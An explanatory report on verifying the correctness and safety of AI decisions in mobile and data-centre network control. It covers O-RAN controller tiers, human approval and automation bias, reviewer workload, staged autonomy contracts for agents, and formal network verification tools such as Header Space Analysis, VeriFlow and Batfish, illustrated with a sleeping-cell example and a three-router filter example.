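# Verifying the Correctness and Safety of AI Decisions in Network Control

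## What an AI control decision is and what checking it involves

Network control means deciding how a communications network behaves while it runs, including which radio cells are on, how much capacity each group of users gets, which path traffic takes, and which settings each device holds. Each such choice is a control decision. For decades, engineers made these decisions by hand or wrote fixed rules to make them. Operators now leave a growing share to AI, meaning software whose behaviour comes largely from training on data. Checking an AI control decision means finding out whether it does what the operator wanted and whether it breaks anything that must never break, preferably before customers notice a problem.

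### How a network is controlled

A mobile network consists of a radio access network (RAN), a transport network and a core. The RAN is made up of base stations and their software, and connects phones to the rest of the network. Each base station serves one or more cells. A cell is the area that one set of radio equipment covers on one frequency band. The transport network carries traffic between the base stations and the operator's sites over fibre and microwave links. The core checks who the subscriber is, sets up calls and data sessions, and passes traffic to the Internet.

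Internet and data-centre networks lack the radio part, but they are also controlled through configuration and routing. Configuration is the settings stored in a device, such as a transmit power or a filter that blocks certain traffic. Routing is the choice of a path for each destination. Engineers once spread this control across thousands of separate devices. Software-defined networking separated the software that makes decisions from the equipment that forwards packets, which made central decision-making by software possible (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026, *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*). An AI model that replaces the central software can affect as much of the network as that software could.

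Automated control usually runs as a closed loop. 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, divides the loop into monitoring, analytics, decision and execution. The effects of an action appear in the next round of measurements.

The speed of a control loop limits who can check it. The clearest set of time scales comes from O-RAN, a family of open specifications that lets operators combine radio equipment and control software from different suppliers. O-RAN control applications run on a RAN intelligent controller (RIC), which has a slow version and a fast version. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (I, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes both, along with a proposal to place applications inside the base station.

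| Where the application runs | Name | Time for one loop | What it works from | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-real-time RIC | rApp | about 1 second or longer | trends across many cells | policies for the fast controller, cell settings |
| Near-real-time RIC | xApp | about 10 milliseconds to 1 second | recent measurements of cells and users | handovers, antenna configuration |
| Inside the base station (proposed) | dApp | under 10 milliseconds | local radio data | scheduling, radio beams |

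The dApp is still a research idea. O-RAN's specifications do not yet treat it as a regular tier, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026).

The controllers work in layers. In an energy-saving example from I and colleagues, an rApp uses a trained model to work out how far a large antenna array can shrink while service stays good enough, and the slow controller passes these limits down as a policy. An xApp then uses current measurements to pick an array configuration within the limits, and the base station applies it. The operator uses the resulting measurements of energy and service quality to judge the saving and decide whether the model needs an update. An engineer has time to read the policy but not each configuration the xApp picks, so approving the policy in effect approves every configuration it allows.

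Automated checks face a time limit too, because they use some of the control loop's time. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 139 families of papers on software that interprets requests and turns them into network decisions. They point out that collecting data, sending messages, waiting for the decision, acting and observing the result must all fit within the same limit. Fifty of the families claimed that the software fits a control loop or a time limit, but only four supported the claim with a measurement that matched it. In one of the reviewers' own tests, every decision met a 10-second limit when requests arrived one at a time, but none did once about five requests arrived per second and a queue formed. Even a check that looks fast on a test bench would lengthen that queue, because it adds time to each decision.

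### The kinds of AI that decide

The most limited kind is a prediction model, which estimates a quantity such as the traffic in a cell over the next hour. A rule then turns the estimate into an action, such as putting the cell to sleep if the estimate is below a threshold. An engineer can read the rule but not the reasons behind the estimate.

A reinforcement-learning controller has no such rule to read, because the weights of a neural network encode its mapping from measurements to actions. Its designers train it by trial and reward, often in a simulator, so the mapping reflects the reward they wrote, including its omissions.

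Language-model agents are the newest kind of AI in network control. *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), from the mobile operator alliance NGMN, describes an AI agent as software that takes in alarms, measurements, trouble tickets and goals, reasons about them, and acts through tools. A tool may be a network controller, a script, or a network digital twin, a software model of the live network on which an agent can try a change first. NGMN expects agents to call existing controllers and rApps as tools rather than replace them, so several kinds of AI may contribute to one change.

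How a decision can be checked depends on whether the software picks from a list or writes something new. An operator can vet a list of permitted actions in advance, but a newly written configuration may be one that nobody has seen before. Li and colleagues found this kind of generation in 94 of their 139 families.

The biggest change is in how much authority operators give these models. According to Belter and Głąbowski, AI models in networks long supplied only predictions and recommendations, while people or conventional software made the final decisions. In newer designs, the model's output controls the network directly.

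### Correctness and safety

A control decision is correct if it does what the operator asked for. It is safe if it breaks none of the conditions that must hold regardless of the request. Engineers call these conditions invariants, and one example is that emergency calls always have coverage. Checking a decision means comparing it with the specification, which is the written set of the operator's goals and the invariants.

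A decision can have either property without the other. A controller that refuses every change is usually safe but never useful. One that saves the requested amount of energy by switching off something people depend on is correct according to the request, but unsafe. It helps to check the two properties separately because goals vary from one request to the next, while invariants mostly stay the same. A team can therefore build an invariant check once and run it on every decision, whichever model produced it.

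But someone has to write the invariant down. Under 3GPP's energy-saving specification, as reproduced in iTecSpec's *Concepts and overview*, a sleeping cell should cause no coverage holes and put no undue load on its neighbours. Each operator decides how much impact on coverage, capacity and service quality is permitted. Software can test against those limits only once the operator has defined them in a form a program can evaluate.

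Correct formatting and device acknowledgement are often mistaken for correctness, but both are weaker properties. Li and colleagues stress that an output can match the required format perfectly and still exceed a shared quota or rest on contradictory observations. An acknowledgement confirms that a device accepted a setting, but it is no evidence that the service works afterwards. Li and colleagues also note that a justified refusal can be the correct answer, even though no service starts.

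### The sleeping cell

Sharma (2026), in *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks*, gives an example of the gap between correctness and safety. An energy-saving rApp switches off cells that carry little traffic. It correctly finds that cell 12 carries none and orders it switched off. But cell 12 is the only cell that provides emergency coverage in its area, so switching it off removes that coverage.

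Sharma, who works at the equipment maker Ericsson, invented the case as an illustration, but the practice behind it is common and sensible. An early 3GPP report, summarised by Sultan of 3GPP, put base stations at up to 80% of a mobile network's carbon emissions, most of it from the radio equipment. The standards already contain some protection. 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0*, the overall description of the 5G radio network, includes a switch-off function meant for capacity boosters, which are cells that add capacity. It can be used, for example, where the operator can tell these cells apart from the ones that give basic coverage. Under the specification, a base station may put its own booster cell to sleep without outside approval, typically based on load figures.

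Products and specifications add further precautions. Rimedo Labs' *Cell ON/OFF Switching rApp* has users moved to the underlying coverage layer and sends the sleep command only when the cell is empty. The Open Networking Foundation's *Fyuz Webinar Slides* (2023) summarise O-RAN's version of the use case, in which the base station checks for emergency calls in progress and makes the final decision.

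Cell 12 passes both of those tests because it is empty and nobody is calling, but someone may need it for a call tonight. The label that marks it as a coverage cell would keep it on, and so would accurate knowledge of the cell supposed to take over. iTecSpec's *Solutions for energy saving* lists that second cell's operational status among the inputs to the decision. So for the example to happen in a network that follows the standards, one of these pieces of information must be missing, wrong or out of date. For instance, cell 12 may have been a booster until its neighbour failed last week. The accident would then be a failure of information at least as much as a failure of AI, and a smarter model with the same inputs would give the same order.

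### From model output to live change

Sharma describes four steps between a model and the network. The model analyses network data, then produces an output, such as "deactivate cell 12". A management function translates the output into a configuration change, a policy or a control message, and the network carries it out while serving real users.

In advisory mode, the process stops after the output. The proposal appears on an engineer's screen with its estimated saving. The engineer checks the coverage map, sees that nothing else serves the valley, and rejects the proposal. If the engineer had approved it, the translation and the change would have followed.

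Under automatic execution, the model, the message and the cell are the same as before, but the output goes straight to translation without a pause. iTecSpec's *Centralized energy saving activation*, another extract from 3GPP's specification, lists the few steps that remain. The management system switches the cell's energy-saving attribute from "off" to "on" and configures the cell. The cell may then hand over any remaining users, and the management system configures the neighbours. All of these steps succeed in this case.

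According to Sharma, no standard puts a check in that pause. 3GPP's AI management standard does offer a switch for the whole inference function, but it stops good outputs as well as bad ones and helps only after somebody has noticed a problem. Sharma proposes scoring how critical each output is and examining the riskier ones more closely before they take effect.

Some operators have people watch the system and step in when something looks wrong. NGMN calls this a human on the loop, as opposed to a human in the loop, who approves proposals. It still counts as automatic execution because the order to cell 12 takes effect before the person watching reacts.

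### What the reviewer supplied

The engineer who rejected the proposal contributed several things at once, and automatic execution removes them all together.

The most obvious is knowledge of context. An engineer may know that the next site is down for repairs, that a festival starts on Friday, or that cell 12 covers a road with a bad accident record. Much of this never reaches the rApp, and some of it isn't in any database. Without the engineer, this knowledge has to come from better data or from invariants that someone thought of in advance.

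The engineer could also veto a single decision, such as the order for cell 12 to sleep, while letting forty other cells sleep. A gate replaces that veto. It is a check between proposal and execution that can reject a proposal.

Human approval delays changes, which operators mostly regard as a drawback, but the delay also unintentionally limits the harm a faulty application can do. NGMN lists human oversight of major decisions among the causes of slow repairs and longer disruption, which seems right for fault repair. But if an engineer can approve only twenty changes a day, a faulty application can make at most twenty bad changes a day. Automatic execution removes that limit unless someone deliberately sets another, such as the cap of five handover-policy changes a minute that Sharma gives as an example.

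Last, the engineer was personally accountable. Investigators knew whom to ask after an outage, which gave the engineer a reason to double-check decisions. NGMN holds operators accountable for everything their agents initiate, but this doesn't identify the person within the company who should have known about cell 12. Operators would therefore need records of each decision and a named owner for each invariant.

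A reviewer who sees "zero traffic" and clicks "approve" contributes only the delay and their name on the approval. The list describes what a good reviewer contributed and doesn't address how many reviewers were good.

### Levels of autonomy and the five views

The industry rates network autonomy on a scale from 0 (manual) to 5 (fully autonomous), maintained by TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) describes Level 3 machines as helping people decide under human oversight, and Level 4 networks as managing themselves. The corresponding standard, ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Levels of autonomous network* (2024), divides the work into awareness, analysis, decision, execution and intent handling, which means translating goals into instructions. People and the system share the decision at Level 3, the system decides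 alone at Level 4, and at Level 5 it also handles intent. At every level, a decision that a human has reviewed overrides one from the system. Forbes, Licciardi and colleagues (2025), in *AI in the evolution of Autonomous Networks*, still want people at Level 4 for strategic decisions and exceptions. A Level 4 certificate covers one job in one part of the network, such as fault management in the RAN, as Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) notes, and most operators are at Level 2 or 3 overall. The level doesn't show whether anyone reads a particular output, because Level 3 already allows closed loops under rules that people wrote, and ETSI leaves the exact division of labour to each scenario.

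Engineers, operators and regulators hold five views on where the main check belongs. Some would have a person approve every change that matters, since a person may know why an empty cell is needed. Others would have software prove each change safe before it takes effect, by calculating what coverage would remain without cell 12. A more ambitious proposal is to prove before deployment that no input the controller could receive would lead it to switch off the last emergency cell. Many practitioners prefer to check at run time, with a gate that can refuse the order and a quick way to reverse a bad order that gets past it. Others hold that none of this is enough until outsiders, especially regulators, can verify the operator's claims about its checks.

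## The view that a person should approve changes that matter

Several large operators hold some form of this view even as they automate. Deutsche Telekom wants increasingly autonomous networks but is keeping human approval for critical changes, according to *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026). Meanwhile, RAN Guardian, its agent that looks for problems in the radio network, now has a successor called MINDR, which the company says also covers the transport and core networks. RCR Wireless News' *Deutsche Telekom puts AI focus on customer services, network operations* presents this as a move beyond monitoring into operational control.

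AT&T's chief technology officer, Jeremy Legg, told Reuters in October 2026 that full AI control of network operations remains years away because complex failures still need people. EconoTimes' *AT&T, T-Mobile Expand AI Network Tasks* (2026) reports the interview and AT&T's description of its own practice. AT&T says its agents log their actions and work under access limits, with human checkpoints. In its example, agents triage an incident and prepare a repair option, which an engineer then reviews.

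Legg's reason deserves weight because routine faults resemble ones a trained model has seen, while a complex failure may combine a storm, a half-finished upgrade and a faulty sensor in a way it has not. NGMN describes the same limit in today's rule-based automation. When a problem falls outside the rules, staff have to reassess the context, change the workflow or write new scripts. But NGMN also expects AI agents to take over part of that work, so the boundary between what software and staff handle will probably move. Legg was also speaking of the network as a whole, and another AT&T executive, Savoor, told Fierce Network that certain areas already run with high autonomy in closed loops.

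Another reason to require approval is that a review takes minutes, while a bad change to a core router can take down service for hours. Sambar, speaking as AT&T's network president, told the trade site Telecompetitor that putting a new element into service typically means checking hundreds of lines of code, and that a mistake could cause an outage. He wanted AI to check the human's work, but the same reason for a second check applies when AI writes the change and a person reviews it.

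### Where operators stand now

NGMN's August 2026 assessment also places most operators at Level 2 or 3. These operators automate tasks within single parts of the network and keep people in the loop "at least for approvals". They hope to reach Level 4 over the next few years, starting with the scenarios where they expect the best returns. NGMN still lists practical controls for people in or on the loop among the requirements for getting there.

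Generative AI has made less progress in network operations than its publicity suggests. The industry association GSMA found that only 16% of telecom companies' generative-AI deployments involve network operations, according to Fierce Network's *AT&T's AI advice* (2026). Pearce's *Autonomous networks are one thing* (2026) describes agents that analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions, and describes unsupervised execution as a longer-term ambition.

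Older and narrower automation has long changed networks without a person's approval. Tomás (2026) reports in *T-Mobile uses AI to reshape network investment and resilience* that T-Mobile's software adjusted network capacity more than 11,000 times across 12 cities during the 2026 World Cup. During a winter storm in January 2026, T-Mobile's self-organising network, which retunes antennas to cover for failed sites, made more than 30,000 adjustments. T-Mobile said these adjustments, along with generators, helped restore coverage to 98% of affected customers within eight hours. Its technology chief gave Reuters a figure of about 90%, and EconoTimes found no explanation for the difference. Neither figure measures the share of adjustments that were wrong.

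Few advocates of approval object to that kind of automation, because turning an antenna slightly is easy to reverse and affects few people. Their view concerns changes that matter, so someone has to decide which changes those are. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of language-model agents in network and cloud operations by Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), offers a simple score. It adds up how much of the network a change could affect, how far the change departs from patterns known to be safe, and how much of the affected area the operator's tests don't cover. The operator chooses the weights. A change that scored above some threshold would go to a person for approval.

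Cell 12 shows the weakness of any such sorting. An order to put one empty cell to sleep affects little, resembles thousands of earlier orders and uses a well-tested function. It would score low unless the software had data showing that the cell carried emergency coverage, so a person who might have known about the coverage would never see the order. Once an operator reserves human approval for critical changes, the sorting step itself becomes a safety check, and it depends on the same data as the AI.

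### What the reviewer does

A person needs more than a recommendation to review a change usefully. Bilal and colleagues propose giving the reviewer a fixed bundle of information instead of a transcript of the agent's conversation. The bundle contains the proposed difference between the old and new settings, the conditions that must hold before the change, the results of automated checks, a plan for trying the change on a small part of the network, the triggers and steps for rollback, and pointers into the evidence, which is a log of every query the agent ran and its result.

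Suppose the proposal is to let cell 12 and forty similar cells sleep between midnight and five. This changes one attribute per cell, and it requires each cell to be empty and a neighbour to cover its area. The checks have passed. The plan starts with three cells for one night, and the rollback step wakes them if dropped calls nearby rise above a set level. A careful reviewer would follow the pointer for "a neighbour covers its area", find that the neighbour's status record is nine days old, and ask for a fresh one, while a hurried reviewer would approve the proposal without looking.

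The age and origin of evidence matter because operational records vary widely in quality. Even a good procedure goes out of date when the equipment changes. Bilal and colleagues separate authoritative records, such as signed configuration baselines, from advisory ones, such as tickets and written procedures, and from untrusted text, such as chat logs. Under their rule, untrusted text may be used to form a hypothesis, but it must not be the basis for a change without an independent check.

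If the reviewer approves the change, staff make it during a maintenance window, a period (usually at night) when traffic is low and they are ready to reverse it. The approval therefore covers the timing and the plan for reversing the change as well as the setting itself. Laws on high-risk AI may require human oversight in any case.

Two different changes may both pass every automated check and still send some traffic along different paths. This happens most often when rules overlap and the operator's request doesn't say which takes priority. Only a person can choose between the changes, because no automated check can determine what the operator wants. Bilal and colleagues argue that in these cases the agent should stop and ask a short, specific question rather than choose a reasonable default.

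### How well people catch automated errors

The arguments so far depend on the reviewer noticing the bad proposal. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias, and experiments in other fields have found large effects.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid facing the same events. Some students also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted both their training and instruments they knew to be accurate.

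Trained professionals are prone to the same bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to about 20%.

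The number of warnings matters too. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of hospital prescribing software and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often correct, but a person who dismisses most alerts for good reasons gets used to dismissing them.

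This evidence on human approval, the industry's best-known safeguard, all comes from aviation and medicine, and the size of the effect may not carry over to network operations. A network engineer reviewing a planned change has more time than a pilot and can inspect the evidence. But the radiologists saw wrong suggestions in roughly a third of the test cases, while a good network controller might be wrong once in several hundred, and staying alert for such rare errors is probably harder. Bilal and colleagues counted 28 studies that directly evaluate language models on network or cloud operations, and none had a long-term study of the people involved as its main contribution.

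Operators could measure how well their own reviewers catch bad proposals with little effort. A team could add known bad proposals to the review queue, block them from reaching the network, and count how many the reviewers catch. Without such a test, operators can't tell whether a 99% approval rate means that the AI's proposals are good or that reviewers aren't reading them.

### How many reviewers it takes

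The number of reviewers needed is the number of proposals per hour times the minutes each review takes, divided by the minutes per hour a reviewer can spend reviewing. If each review takes three minutes and a reviewer can spend 45 minutes of each hour reviewing, one person can handle 15 proposals an hour.

Operators' published volumes make the calculation more realistic, although they don't show how the work was spread over time. The World Cup lasted 39 days, so 11,000 adjustments come to about 12 an hour around the clock. TelecomTV's *DT, Google Cloud expand agentic AI collaboration with MINDR* (2026) reports that RAN Guardian has identified 237,000 events so far in 2026, which would be 27 an hour even if spread over the full year. An event is something the agent noticed and may not lead to a change, so this figure only indicates the workload of reviewing every event. The storm row below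 assumes that the 30,000 adjustments were spread evenly over three days.

| Case | Proposals per hour | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile, World Cup, spread evenly | 12 | 1 |
| T-Mobile, World Cup, each day's work within four hours | 71 | 5 |
| Deutsche Telekom, RAN Guardian events | 27 | 2 |
| T-Mobile, winter storm over three days | 417 | 28 |
| One fast control application, one decision per second | 3,600 | 240 |

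Keeping one post filled day and night takes about five employees, so the storm row implies a staff of around 140. No operator would employ that many people just to be ready for a storm.

The top rows are more surprising, because a single engineer at a time could have approved every World Cup adjustment if the adjustments had arrived evenly. But capacity adjustments are useful when a crowd arrives, so they can't wait in a queue for approval. For fast control applications, even 240 reviewers would be useless, since the control loop would run 180 times during each three-minute review.

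Waiting for approval protects customers from a faulty application, but it can also harm them by delaying a correct change. After a site fails, people nearby have no signal until the neighbouring antennas change. If an engineer takes twenty minutes to get to the proposal, those people go without coverage for that time, possibly during an emergency. Deutsche Telekom says that RAN Guardian has cut the handling of major events from hours to around a minute. Adding a three-minute review would keep most of that gain, provided that somebody is free to start it at once.

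Suppose that one proposal in 500 is bad. A reviewer who handles 15 an hour would see a bad one about every 33 hours, or once in four shifts. In the storm, 60 of the 30,000 adjustments would be bad, and reviewers who caught half of them would still let 30 through after 1,500 hours of work. In the same time, they could give 4,500 major changes a twenty-minute review each. These figures support requiring approval for changes that are few, slow and consequential, such as routing policy, software upgrades and anything that affects the core, but not for every output.

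### Granting authority in steps

Most operators revisit the choice between approval and automation over time. In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Philippe Ensarguet of the French operator Orange describes a progression in which AI first assists people, then recommends actions, then acts within defined boundaries, and finally coordinates work across several parts of the network. Operators must earn trust and show business value at each step, and autonomy isn't a goal in itself. On this account, operators start with human approval and can end it once the AI has a good enough record.

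But "earning trust" is vague, and an operator under pressure to cut costs may decide too soon that an agent has earned it. Bilal and colleagues try to make each step precise. Their ladder has four rungs, each with what they call an operational assurance contract, which lists what the agent may do and what the surrounding system must provide in return.

| Rung | Permitted tools | Required evidence | Gates | Rollout, rollback and audit |
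|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | search, summarise, suggest queries | observations linked to their sources, with their age where known | source citations, redaction, rate limits | log of queries; nothing to roll back |
| Analyst | the same, plus diagnostic tools | competing explanations, checks for contradictions | rules for stopping and escalating; no unsupervised changes | record that includes rejected explanations; handover to a person when unsure |
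| Planner–executor | may draft changes and apply some through approved, limited tools | the proposed difference, preconditions, risk estimate, proof that rollback is possible | checks of policy and invariants | staged rollout, rollback plan, signed record, observation period afterwards |
| Closed loop | may act continuously within a narrow range | continuous measurements, the condition that triggered the action, signs of recovery | strict limits on action, constant monitoring, automatic rollback | signed log of actions, regular audit of repeated ones |

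The contract also sets budgets for cost, time and risk. An agent that exhausts one must stop or hand over to a person. A run satisfies the contract only if the agent collected all the required evidence, stayed within its budgets, passed a gate it could not bypass before executing each action, and followed the rules for rollout, rollback and audit.

The rung depends on the task, so the same language model could be an analyst for core routing and a planner–executor for energy saving. In the sleeping-cell case, a copilot would fetch a month of traffic figures for cell 12. An analyst would explain why the cell is empty and identify a neighbouring cell that could take over. A planner–executor would draft the order to put it to sleep, along with a test on a few cells and a way to wake them. A closed-loop system would put cells to sleep every night, but only those on an engineer-approved list of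 booster cells, which would not include cell 12.

The contract is more useful than a general autonomy level for two reasons. It separates the authority to propose a change from the authority to execute it, which TM Forum's levels leave partly to each scenario. It also requires the operator to have certain mechanisms, such as a working rollback, before an agent can be promoted. A long run of good answers isn't enough, because diagnosing faults correctly doesn't show how an agent behaves when a change goes wrong halfway through.

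The contract is a proposal. Bilal and colleagues assembled it from existing practice and research, and they say that nobody has validated every part of it at every rung. The operator also still has to do the hard part, which is setting the numbers, including how much risk is acceptable.

### Where the evidence thins

Bilal and colleagues asked whether assurance increases as AI systems gain authority. They searched work published up to late August 2026 and narrowed 4,886 records to 185. Only 28 of those evaluated language models directly on network or cloud operations, and 13 of these tested a working system.

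Of the 13 systems, one was a copilot, seven were analysts and five were planner–executors. Six of the eight copilots and analysts were connected to production systems, so the evidence for reading and diagnosis comes largely from real operations. Four of the planner–executors ran only in controlled settings such as testbeds, and the fifth drew on an operational case. No system showed broad closed-loop control with independent assurance. No study tested the whole chain from proposal through independent checking and execution to rollback, and none contained an independent assessment of a rollback mechanism.

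The survey calls this the capability–assurance gap. Evidence is fairly strong where an agent can only waste someone's time, but much less complete where it could cause an outage.

Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that thirteen systems are too few for percentages. Companies also run agents they never describe in public, so some of the missing tests may exist unpublished. No one independently repeated the team's screening. The survey covers language-model agents, so it has little bearing on software like T-Mobile's antenna tuning, which has a long operating history. Even so, the tests are missing where advocates of approval would expect. An operator that wants to let a language-model agent change live configurations today has to produce most of the evidence itself. Until it has done so, having a person approve changes before the agent makes them is a reasonable default.

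Operators usually get such evidence by running the agent in advisory mode for some months, then comparing its proposals with the engineers' decisions. This works well for diagnosis, where the true cause is usually found. It works less well for changes, because nobody learns what a rejected proposal would have done, and automation bias makes engineers accept proposals more often than they otherwise would. Planting errors among the proposals would correct for this bias. Trying rejected proposals on a digital twin can help show what they would have done, to the extent that the twin resembles the network.

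### From approving decisions to setting limits

As an agent gains autonomy, people stop approving its individual decisions and take on other work. Blackman's *Where the agentic world kicks in* (2026) reports that Verizon wants AI to reason across different parts of the network and take action, while the operator keeps control of intent, outcomes and guardrails. The equipment maker Ericsson and the Australian operator Telstra are working on a similar move, from workflows that people define to systems that plan, validate and execute changes from a statement of intent, according to RCR Wireless News' *Ericsson and Telstra put intent and knowledge at the center* (2026).

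Setting limits means deciding in advance which cells may sleep, at what hours, and how many at once. This suits people better than reading hundreds of near-identical proposals. An engineer can spend a whole day on one limit, ask colleagues who know the area, and test it against last year's outages. But one approval now covers thousands of decisions, so one mistake can affect all of them. If the engineer leaves cell 12 on the list of boosters, no later reviewer will question it. A correct list can also become wrong when the network changes, for example when a site closes, so somebody has to be responsible for it and review it on a schedule.

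When the agent stops, it passes the exception to a person. Bilal and colleagues list the usual causes as missing evidence, observations that keep contradicting each other, a failed gate, an exhausted budget, or a request beyond the agent's authority. If 1% of the storm adjustments became exceptions and each took fifteen minutes, two engineers could in theory handle them. But Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating the easy work leaves people with the hardest cases and takes away the practice that prepared them. An engineer who hasn't tuned a network by hand for two years will have to handle exceptions during the worst storm of the winter. Legg's point about complex failures applies here, since a network that needs people for its hardest failures also has to keep those people in practice.

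Auditing means checking a random sample of decisions after they take effect. It scales well because the workload depends on how rare an error the operator wants to detect, and hardly at all on how many decisions the AI makes. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, an auditor needs a sample of about three divided by the error rate. If one decision in 500 is wrong, that is 1,500 decisions, or 75 hours at three minutes each, whether the AI made 30,000 decisions or 30 million. This assumes that the auditor recognises every error in the sample. An auditor who catches only half of them needs a sample twice as large.

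Random sampling is a poor way to find very rare, serious errors. If one sleep order in 100,000 removes emergency coverage, the auditor would have to review about 300,000 decisions, which would take 15,000 hours, to have the same chance of finding one. It would be better to audit every order that affects a cell near a hospital, a tunnel or a coast road, and to sample the rest. With either method, the auditor would find the order for cell 12 only after the cell had gone to sleep.

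## The view that the change should be proved safe before it is applied

An approver can miss a bad change, and an auditor finds it only after it has taken effect. Supporters of proof would instead have software calculate what a change would do to the network and compare the result with the specification. If the calculation covers every case, they argue, it doesn't matter whether an engineer or a language model wrote the change. *VeriFlow* (Khurshid, Zou and colleagues, 2013) similarly argued that an operator who checks the network's resulting behaviour doesn't need to inspect or trust the central control software that produced it.

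Proving a change safe before applying it suits AI because a neural network's output is an ordinary configuration, which existing tools can analyse even though nobody can read the network's weights.

### How network verification works

Engineers usually test a network by sending sample packets through it. But devices treat packets differently depending on the header, which contains the addresses and other fields at the front of each packet. One packet's arrival is therefore weak evidence that the next will arrive. Verification covers all possible headers at once.

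*Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown, 2012) treats a header as a string of L bits and ignores what the fields mean. Each possible header is a point in a space of 2^L points, and a group of packets is a region of that space. A pattern of 0, 1 and x describes a region. The x stands for either value, so 10xx covers four headers.

Each device is a function T on this space. It takes a header h and the port p where the packet arrives, and returns the header and port with which the packet leaves. If the device drops the packet, the function returns nothing. A second function, Γ, represents the links by carrying a packet from the port at one end to the port at the other. For a path through three devices, the packets that come out are

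T₃(Γ(T₂(Γ(T₁(h, p)))))

To find what host a can send to host b, the software starts with a header made entirely of x's, applies the functions along every path from a to b, and combines the results. If nothing is left, a cannot reach b. Otherwise, the software can run the functions backwards to find the headers that a would have to send.

Invariants become statements about these regions. "Customer A cannot reach customer B" means that the region arriving at B from A is empty. "No packet circles forever" means that no region keeps returning to the port where it started.

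A 100-bit header has about 10^30 possible values, too many to check one at a time. When the method checks regions instead, the computation grows roughly with the square of the number of rules per device, as long as each region matches only a few rules at each step. Kazemian and colleagues tried the method on Stanford University's backbone, which had 757,000 forwarding entries. On a laptop, building the model took 151 seconds and searching for loops from 30 ports took 560 seconds. They found endless loops affecting packets to ten addresses. Two virtual networks caused the loops by passing packets back and forth, even though each had its own working protection against loops.

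### A filter on three routers

A small example shows how a change can pass a syntax check but fail a reachability check. Router A collects traffic from base stations and sends it to router B, which passes it to router C at the entrance to the core. A backup link connects A directly to C. Headers have four bits. The first two identify the sender (00 for phones, 01 for security cameras), and the last two identify the destination (10 for the emergency-call server). The invariant is that phones can always reach that server.

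The cameras are infected with a virus, so the operator asks an AI to block all camera traffic at B. The correct filter drops 01xx, but the AI writes 0xxx, which is one bit too broad.

This filter passes a syntax check because its pattern has four valid symbols and the command has the right form. Router B would accept and acknowledge it. The reachability check also needs the rule that two patterns overlap unless one has a 0 where the other has a 1. Phone traffic, 00xx, falls entirely within 0xxx but doesn't overlap with 01xx, because their second bits differ.

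| | AI's filter: drop 0xxx | Corrected filter: drop 01xx |
|---|---|---|
| Phone packets entering at A | 00xx | 00xx |
| Phone packets that B drops | 00xx | none |
| Phone packets reaching C | none | 00xx |
| Camera packets reaching C | none | none |
| Request: block the cameras | met | met |
| Invariant: phones reach the emergency server | broken, for example by 0010 | holds |

The verifier returns the header 0010 as a counterexample, along with the rule at B that drops it. The AI's filter is correct because it blocks the cameras as requested, but it is unsafe. A filter that dropped only 010x would be safe but incorrect, because cameras could still reach two of the four destinations. A verifier must therefore check a change against the operator's goal as well as the invariants.

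### Checking forwarding state and checking configurations

The calculation above uses forwarding state, the tables that devices consult to decide where each packet goes. VeriFlow checks forwarding state in networks where a central controller writes these tables. It sits between the controller and the devices and intercepts each new rule. It finds the existing rules that overlap with the new one and divides the affected packets into classes, so that each device treats all packets in a class the same way. For each class, it draws a graph of where the packets go and searches it for loops, dead ends and forbidden destinations. VeriFlow can refuse a rule that breaks an invariant, or let it through and raise an alarm.

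VeriFlow is fast because it checks only what a change affects. In Khurshid and colleagues' tests with realistic routing updates, about 99% of changes affected fewer than ten classes, and a check took hundreds of microseconds. A check would therefore be short enough for even the fastest control loops described earlier, although VeriFlow checks packet forwarding, not radio settings.

Many networks have no such controller. Engineers edit the configurations, and the routers exchange messages to compute their own forwarding tables. Checking those tables finds a mistake only after they have changed. Batfish, which Fogel, Fung and colleagues introduced in *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, instead calculates the tables that a proposed configuration would produce before it is applied. It takes as input the configurations, the map of links, and assumptions about which links are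 working and which routes neighbouring networks announce. Batfish simulates the routing protocols until the routes stop changing, checks the resulting tables, and traces any violation back to the configuration.

Working from configurations also makes it possible to check hypothetical situations, such as a link failure. In the three-router network, the corrected filter passes a check of the current forwarding state. But if the link between A and B fails, A will send its traffic over the backup link to C, which has no filter, and the infected cameras will reach the core. Batfish can find this by repeating the calculation with that link marked as down. Fogel and colleagues describe a similar error, based on a university's real configurations, in which a router's list of acceptable routes lacked one address range. A second router carried the traffic, so nobody would have noticed the error until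 that router failed.

The number of failure cases to check grows quickly. A network with 200 links has 200 possible single-link failures and 19,900 possible pairs. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification* (Beckett, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) presents Minesweeper, a tool that avoids simulating these cases one by one. It expresses every state in which routing could settle as a single logic problem, then searches for a state that violates the required property. It found 120 violations in 152 real networks belonging to a cloud provider.

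Checking configurations has a weakness too, because the result depends on a model of how routers behave. Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, report that most of their modelling errors came from cases that manufacturers don't document, such as a router configured to use an undefined routing policy. Forwarding state shows what the devices actually hold, including the effects of software bugs. An operator can check the configuration before a change and the forwarding state afterwards.

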